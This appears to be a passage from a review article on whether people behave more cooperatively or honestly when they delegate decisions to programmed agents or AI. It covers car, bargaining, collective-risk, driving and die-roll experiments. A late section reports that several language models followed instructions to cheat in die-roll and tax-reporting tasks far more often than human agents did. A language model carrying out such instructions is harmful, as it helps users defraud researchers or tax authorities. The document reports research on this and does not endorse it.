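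The team ran a second experiment to find the reason. They hypothesized that programming makes the short-term reward for selfishness less salient, meaning that it takes up less of a person's attention. Pacific Standard reports that the follow-up experiments supported this, and de Melo and colleagues state it as the cause. Someone programming the car chooses how it should behave on the whole journey, rather than whether to be comfortable now at a single stop. But the cars existed only on a screen and nobody was hot, so the less salient reward was presumably the payoff for using the air conditioning. The experiment provides little evidence of how a sweating driver would choose.

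Participants who programmed their cars may have cooperated more because they set all ten stops in advance and could not change their choices if they lost patience halfway, as drivers deciding stop by stop could. In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their cars between rounds, and those who programmed still cooperated more. Binding commitment is therefore not the whole explanation. Inertia could still contribute, because a person who has set the car to cooperate must act to change it, while a driver makes a new choice each time.

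The fourth experiment varied how the other players behaved. Participants who programmed their cars cooperated more than those who drove, whether the others were cooperative or competitive. They also took experience into account when programming, so they did not cooperate unconditionally, which would have made them easy to exploit.

The fifth experiment found the effect again in an abstract version of the dilemma, without cars. In the driving version, running the air conditioning makes the group worse off but also has an environmental meaning, so people who planned ahead might have cooperated more only because they remembered their green principles. The abstract version makes that explanation unlikely. A later study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, gives some support to the driving result, as it also found more cooperation among people who programmed their vehicles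 in advance.

### Why deciding in advance might matter

One of the team's oldest explanations is reputation, which de Melo and colleagues later rejected because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. That doesn't rule reputation out, since people may bring habits from everyday life, where others do know whose agent they are dealing with. Experiment 3 is better evidence against it, because responders who filled in the list had no agent to represent them and refused as many offers as responders who had one. Reputation could still have influenced proposers, whom Experiment 3 did not include.

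Another explanation is that people who answer a whole list of possible offers look for one rule that covers them all. This explanation fits responders better than proposers, and programming did have a larger effect on responders. By the journal article's measure, programming accounted for about 9% of the variation in responders' decisions in Experiment 2 and about 2% of that in proposers' offers in Experiment 1. But proposers entered a single number, whether they had an agent or not, and some of them still offered more. If the effect on proposers is real, something other than the list must have caused it.

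Blount and Bazerman found that people cared more about fairness when they answered possible offers one at a time than when they saw them all at once. If people became fairer because they compared the options and tried to be consistent, seeing all the offers together should have helped at least as much. Perhaps people become fairer because they have to stop and consider each offer separately.

De Melo and colleagues suggest in their journal article that programming an agent may also lead people to think more abstractly. They cite experiments by Agerström and Björklund in which people judged questionable behaviour more harshly when it was set in the distant future. But the participants who programmed agents were deciding only minutes ahead, and the team did not measure how abstractly they were thinking.

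The explanation from the car experiments, that the short-term reward becomes less salient, applies most widely. It fits a proposer who could keep more tickets, a responder offered 2 tickets and a driver who could have cool air now. It also works for a single decision, with no list to compare. Its weakness is that it would explain the stubborn sellers just as well, because a seller who focuses less on the points available will be slower to accept a poor deal, whether or not fairness plays a part.

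None of these explanations easily accounts for Brandts and Charness's finding that the strategy method made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken. If deciding in advance is enough to make people cooperate, their participants should have cooperated more too. The car experiments had four players and ten rounds, and perhaps people need to see a whole series of choices together before the selfish reward for each choice starts to look small. De Melo and colleagues could test this by having participants program a car for a single stop.

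## Whether the finding holds when decisions are delegated to AI

If people choose more considerately when they set a machine's behaviour in advance, designers have a reason to let them do so. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that car manufacturers consider giving owners some control over what an automated vehicle does in an emergency, within limits that governments and the manufacturers set. They expect this to make people more willing to adopt such cars. In a 2019 U.S. Army Research Laboratory release, de Melo said that governments, manufacturers and the people who control the machines would probably share programming decisions, and that their interests would compete. People tend to want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible and their own to protect the driver.

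The 2021 paper tests how owners would use such control. Participants programmed a car that would enter a tunnel and find five pedestrians in the road. It could swerve into the wall and endanger the driver, or carry on and endanger the pedestrians. In the first experiment, with 94 people, the risk of serious injury was the same for everyone and ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants were less likely to choose the wall as the risk rose, so they evidently gave their own safety extra weight. Someone who only wanted to minimise injuries would, if anything, have chosen it more often. At a 10% risk, driving on causes 0.5 injuries on average and swerving 0.1, while at 90% the figures are 4.5 and 0.9.

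Participants still took the pedestrians' safety into account. In the third experiment, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. Their answers rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so they accepted a somewhat larger risk to themselves than the five pedestrians faced. In the fourth, 200 people were first told how earlier participants had supposedly chosen. They chose the wall more often when told that others had done so, but many chose it even when told that others had mostly protected themselves. De Melo and colleagues use this result to argue against Gogoll and Müller, who claim that owners would all end up choosing self-protection and that an outside institution should therefore impose the setting.

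The choices were hypothetical, however, so participants risked nothing by choosing to sacrifice themselves. Every participant also programmed a car, so the study cannot show whether they would have been more selfish if they had been driving.

Manufacturers may influence owners' decisions through a system's initial settings, even when owners can change them. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* repeated the comparison between programming and driving with Chinese participants, some of whom could change the system's automatic decisions. Their final choices were more cooperative when the initial settings were more cooperative. The paper also reports that Chinese participants mixed cooperation and defection fairly evenly, while many Western participants did one or the other throughout. It attributes this difference to the Chinese ideal of moderation, but the Western figures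 come from other studies, so differences in procedure might explain it just as well.

### Groups with a target to reach

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), a team based mainly in Brussels, tested delegation in a different social dilemma in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Each member of a six-person group started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything. Each player therefore did best when the others paid enough to reach the target.

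Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and others set an agent's responses themselves. Groups succeeded 87% of the time with ready-made agents (13 of 15), 87.5% with customised agents (7 of 8), and 67% when people played directly (8 of 12). Participants rarely programmed an agent to be greedy. Only 8% of the customised agents never contributed, while 31% always gave 2 units, exactly a fair share. Another 41% contributed mainly when the rest of the group had given too little.

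Fernández Domingos and colleagues think agents work as commitment devices, which stop people from abandoning a good plan when they feel tempted or betrayed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, gives the same explanation. But few groups were tested. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, and the difference from direct play was not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = .20). The direct-play groups also came from an earlier study by the same researchers.

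The benefit disappeared in mixed groups. The researchers placed three people with three agents taken from groups that had succeeded, expecting the agents to encourage the humans. Only 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same rate as people playing alone. In the groups that failed, 12 of 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Most participants in the delegation groups said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though those groups had done better.

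A larger experiment found that agents can make groups less successful. For *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in groups of four. Participants with agents set how much their agent would pay for each average contribution by the others. They could also have it switch to a second set of responses once the account reached a chosen level.

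| | Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Terrucha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 6 | 4 |
| Target | 120 | 80 |
| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | 90% | 50% |
| Left after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | 20 | 20 |
| Average left if nobody pays | 4 | 20 |
| Groups that succeeded, playing directly | 67% | 84% |
| Groups that succeeded, through agents | 87% | 59% |

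The success rates for Terrucha and colleagues are for the first of two games and combine two versions of the experiment. In one version, players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins in each round. Groups with agents paid in an average of 92 coins in the first game, more than groups without agents (p = .006), but they did not succeed more often. In the other version, where players could pay any whole number of coins from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, compared with about half of those with agents.

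Terrucha and colleagues blame a lack of precision. A person who sees 76 coins in the account in the last round can add what is missing, but an agent only follows its instructions. Some groups with agents narrowly missed the target, and others paid far more than they needed to. The larger contributions may therefore have been partly selfish, since people who cannot correct a shortfall later have a reason to contribute extra.

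This problem would have mattered less in the team's car experiments, because leaving the air conditioning off helped the group whatever the others did, and the group had no threshold to reach. An agent can therefore carry out a cooperative intention well in one dilemma and badly in another.

After the first game, the players unexpectedly played a second with the same group. People whose agents had failed raised their contributions, while groups that had failed in direct play tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate treat a failure as a mistake to correct rather than a betrayal to punish. But only seven groups that played directly had failed. Participants with agents also saw between games how the other members had programmed theirs, so they could tell whether an agent was poorly programmed or its owner was greedy. That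 information, rather than delegation itself, may have prevented resentment.

### Assistance that weakened reciprocity

Other experiments found worse behaviour when machines took over decisions. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people steer small robotic cars towards each other over the internet, on a road with room for only one. Drivers earned more the faster they arrived, and leaving the road slowed them down. Each round was a game of chicken, but a pair could do well over ten rounds by taking turns.

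When people had full control of the cars, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised this rate to 48.6%, apparently because slower cars gave people time to coordinate. Automatic steering, which swerved both cars at the last moment, cut the rate to 4.7%. Pairs that could send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" took turns in 24.7% of rounds with manual control, but never with automatic steering alone.

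Automatic steering also changed what drivers stood to gain. In an invented example, an unobstructed trip is worth 10 points, giving way loses a driver 4, and a crash leaves both drivers with nothing. A driver who expects the other to go straight should then give way and take 6. If automatic swerving loses each driver only 1 point, two drivers who both go straight get 9 each, and neither would gain by giving way. The actual earnings show a similar pattern. People with automatic steering, who had stopped giving way, earned more than those in any other condition, including those who successfully took turns.

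Shirado and colleagues have better evidence of harm from cars with both automatic systems. In these cars, players did worse when the machine swerved for them than when they gave way themselves, so taking turns still gave the best results. Yet pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. In a further test, 15 pairs lost automatic steering halfway through the game but did not give way more often in the remaining five rounds.

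None of these drivers set a policy in advance, and de Melo and colleagues think that setting one is what makes people more considerate. The drivers drove as they liked and relied on the car to deal with the consequences. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding about programming, but it is a reason to be wary of machines that spare people from having to consider each other.

### Explicit rules and dishonesty

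*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with that finding. The researchers paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest throughout.

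Some of the others gave the machine explicit rules for what to report for each of the six possible rolls. These rules closely resemble the list that responders filled in for de Melo's team, but only about 75% of these participants chose honest ones, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Honesty fell to about 50% when people trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

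The last figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked a position at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. The general pattern is still sound, because the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

Neither team ran the other's task, so any explanation of why explicit rules raised cooperation in one and lowered honesty in the other is an inference. A selfish driver in the car experiments made things worse for three other players who faced the same choice, while a false die roll cost the researchers a few cents. This difference cannot explain why people lied more through a machine, because lying harmed no other player when they reported the rolls themselves either.

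Deniability does not explain the first drop very well, because someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever it sees a 2 can hardly claim to have been misunderstood. It explains the later drops better, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out a lie. Even with explicit rules, though, the machine makes the false statement, and some people may find that easier than making it themselves.

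The norms also differ in how well they hold when people decide in advance. A proposer or responder who thinks about dividing money in general can default to equal shares. Someone who reports a die roll directly sees the true number on the screen and must type a different one to cheat, up to ten times. Someone who fills in a table of rules has no roll to lie about yet. Programming may therefore weaken the influence of whatever is most vivid at the moment of decision, which was presumably the reward for selfishness in the car experiments and was the true number in the die task.

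The strategy method could test this idea. Participants would fill in the same table of die rolls but then report the results themselves. If honesty still fell to 75%, deciding in advance would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 95%, the extra cheating would probably be due to the machine doing the reporting.

People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose past behaviour they know. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people preferred human agents who gave the least to others. Köbis and colleagues found that people preferred agents with a record of dishonest reports, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, participants favoured cooperative agents. Their own money depended on the group's success, so choosing a selfish agent put that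 money at risk.

### Agents that interpret their instructions

De Melo's bargaining agents mostly followed a complete list of instructions, but a language model can take a request in ordinary words and decide the details itself. If people become fairer because they have to consider each possible offer, that effect may disappear when they just ask an agent to get them a good deal. This too is an inference, but the low honesty seen with the profit dial gives some reason to take it seriously.

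People were less dishonest when they wrote instructions than when they set a dial. In a later experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for the die task. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules. People asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. Having to put a request into words may discourage dishonesty even when the agent can fill in the details.

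When instructed to cheat as much as possible, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Human agents often refused, although refusing cost them money. The researchers then tried a task in which participants reported income for tax, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

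Warnings against dishonesty helped, and the most reliable one explicitly forbade the exact behaviour and came at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on most models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Other people's reactions to an agent also affect its owner. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. That player still received the money, so the other player's choices always affected a real person. The table gives the results for four of the games.

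| Participant's choice | When a human decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular answer in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth, the ultimatum game, participants offered less when ChatGPT would answer for the responder (an average of 4.53, compared with 4.81). De Melo and colleagues had found the same with much simpler agents. But participants in this study also seem to have been wary. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT, and they cooperated less in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Karpus and colleagues had found no such pessimism about AI players, perhaps because they described theirs as reasoning like a human.

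*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ChatGPT usually chose what was best for the two players together, except in the coordination game, where it often missed the obvious answer. Participants' caution toward it was therefore mostly misplaced. The fair agents that Wang and colleagues tested did not meet this caution, perhaps because they could win trust by exchanging messages before each choice.

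The drop in cooperation vanished when people could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Participants delegated slightly more often when they could hide it (41% of the time) than when they could not (38%). People who delegate to an AI therefore have some incentive to conceal it. Petrova points out that laws requiring disclosure, such as the European Union's AI Act, could therefore reduce cooperation. Hiding the AI would avoid that reduction only by withholding information the other player evidently cares about.

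Dvorak and colleagues also tested a personalised agent. Before the games, some participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT then made decisions as a person with those preferences might. This made no difference to how others treated the agent or to how often people delegated. Answering seven questions gives much less precise control than programming an answer to every offer. The other players also apparently knew only that the agent was personalised, not what its owner had asked for, so a fair owner could get no credit for fair instructions. Showing those instructions to the other players might work better, as it may have done for the groups in Terrucha's experiment that could inspect each other's agents.
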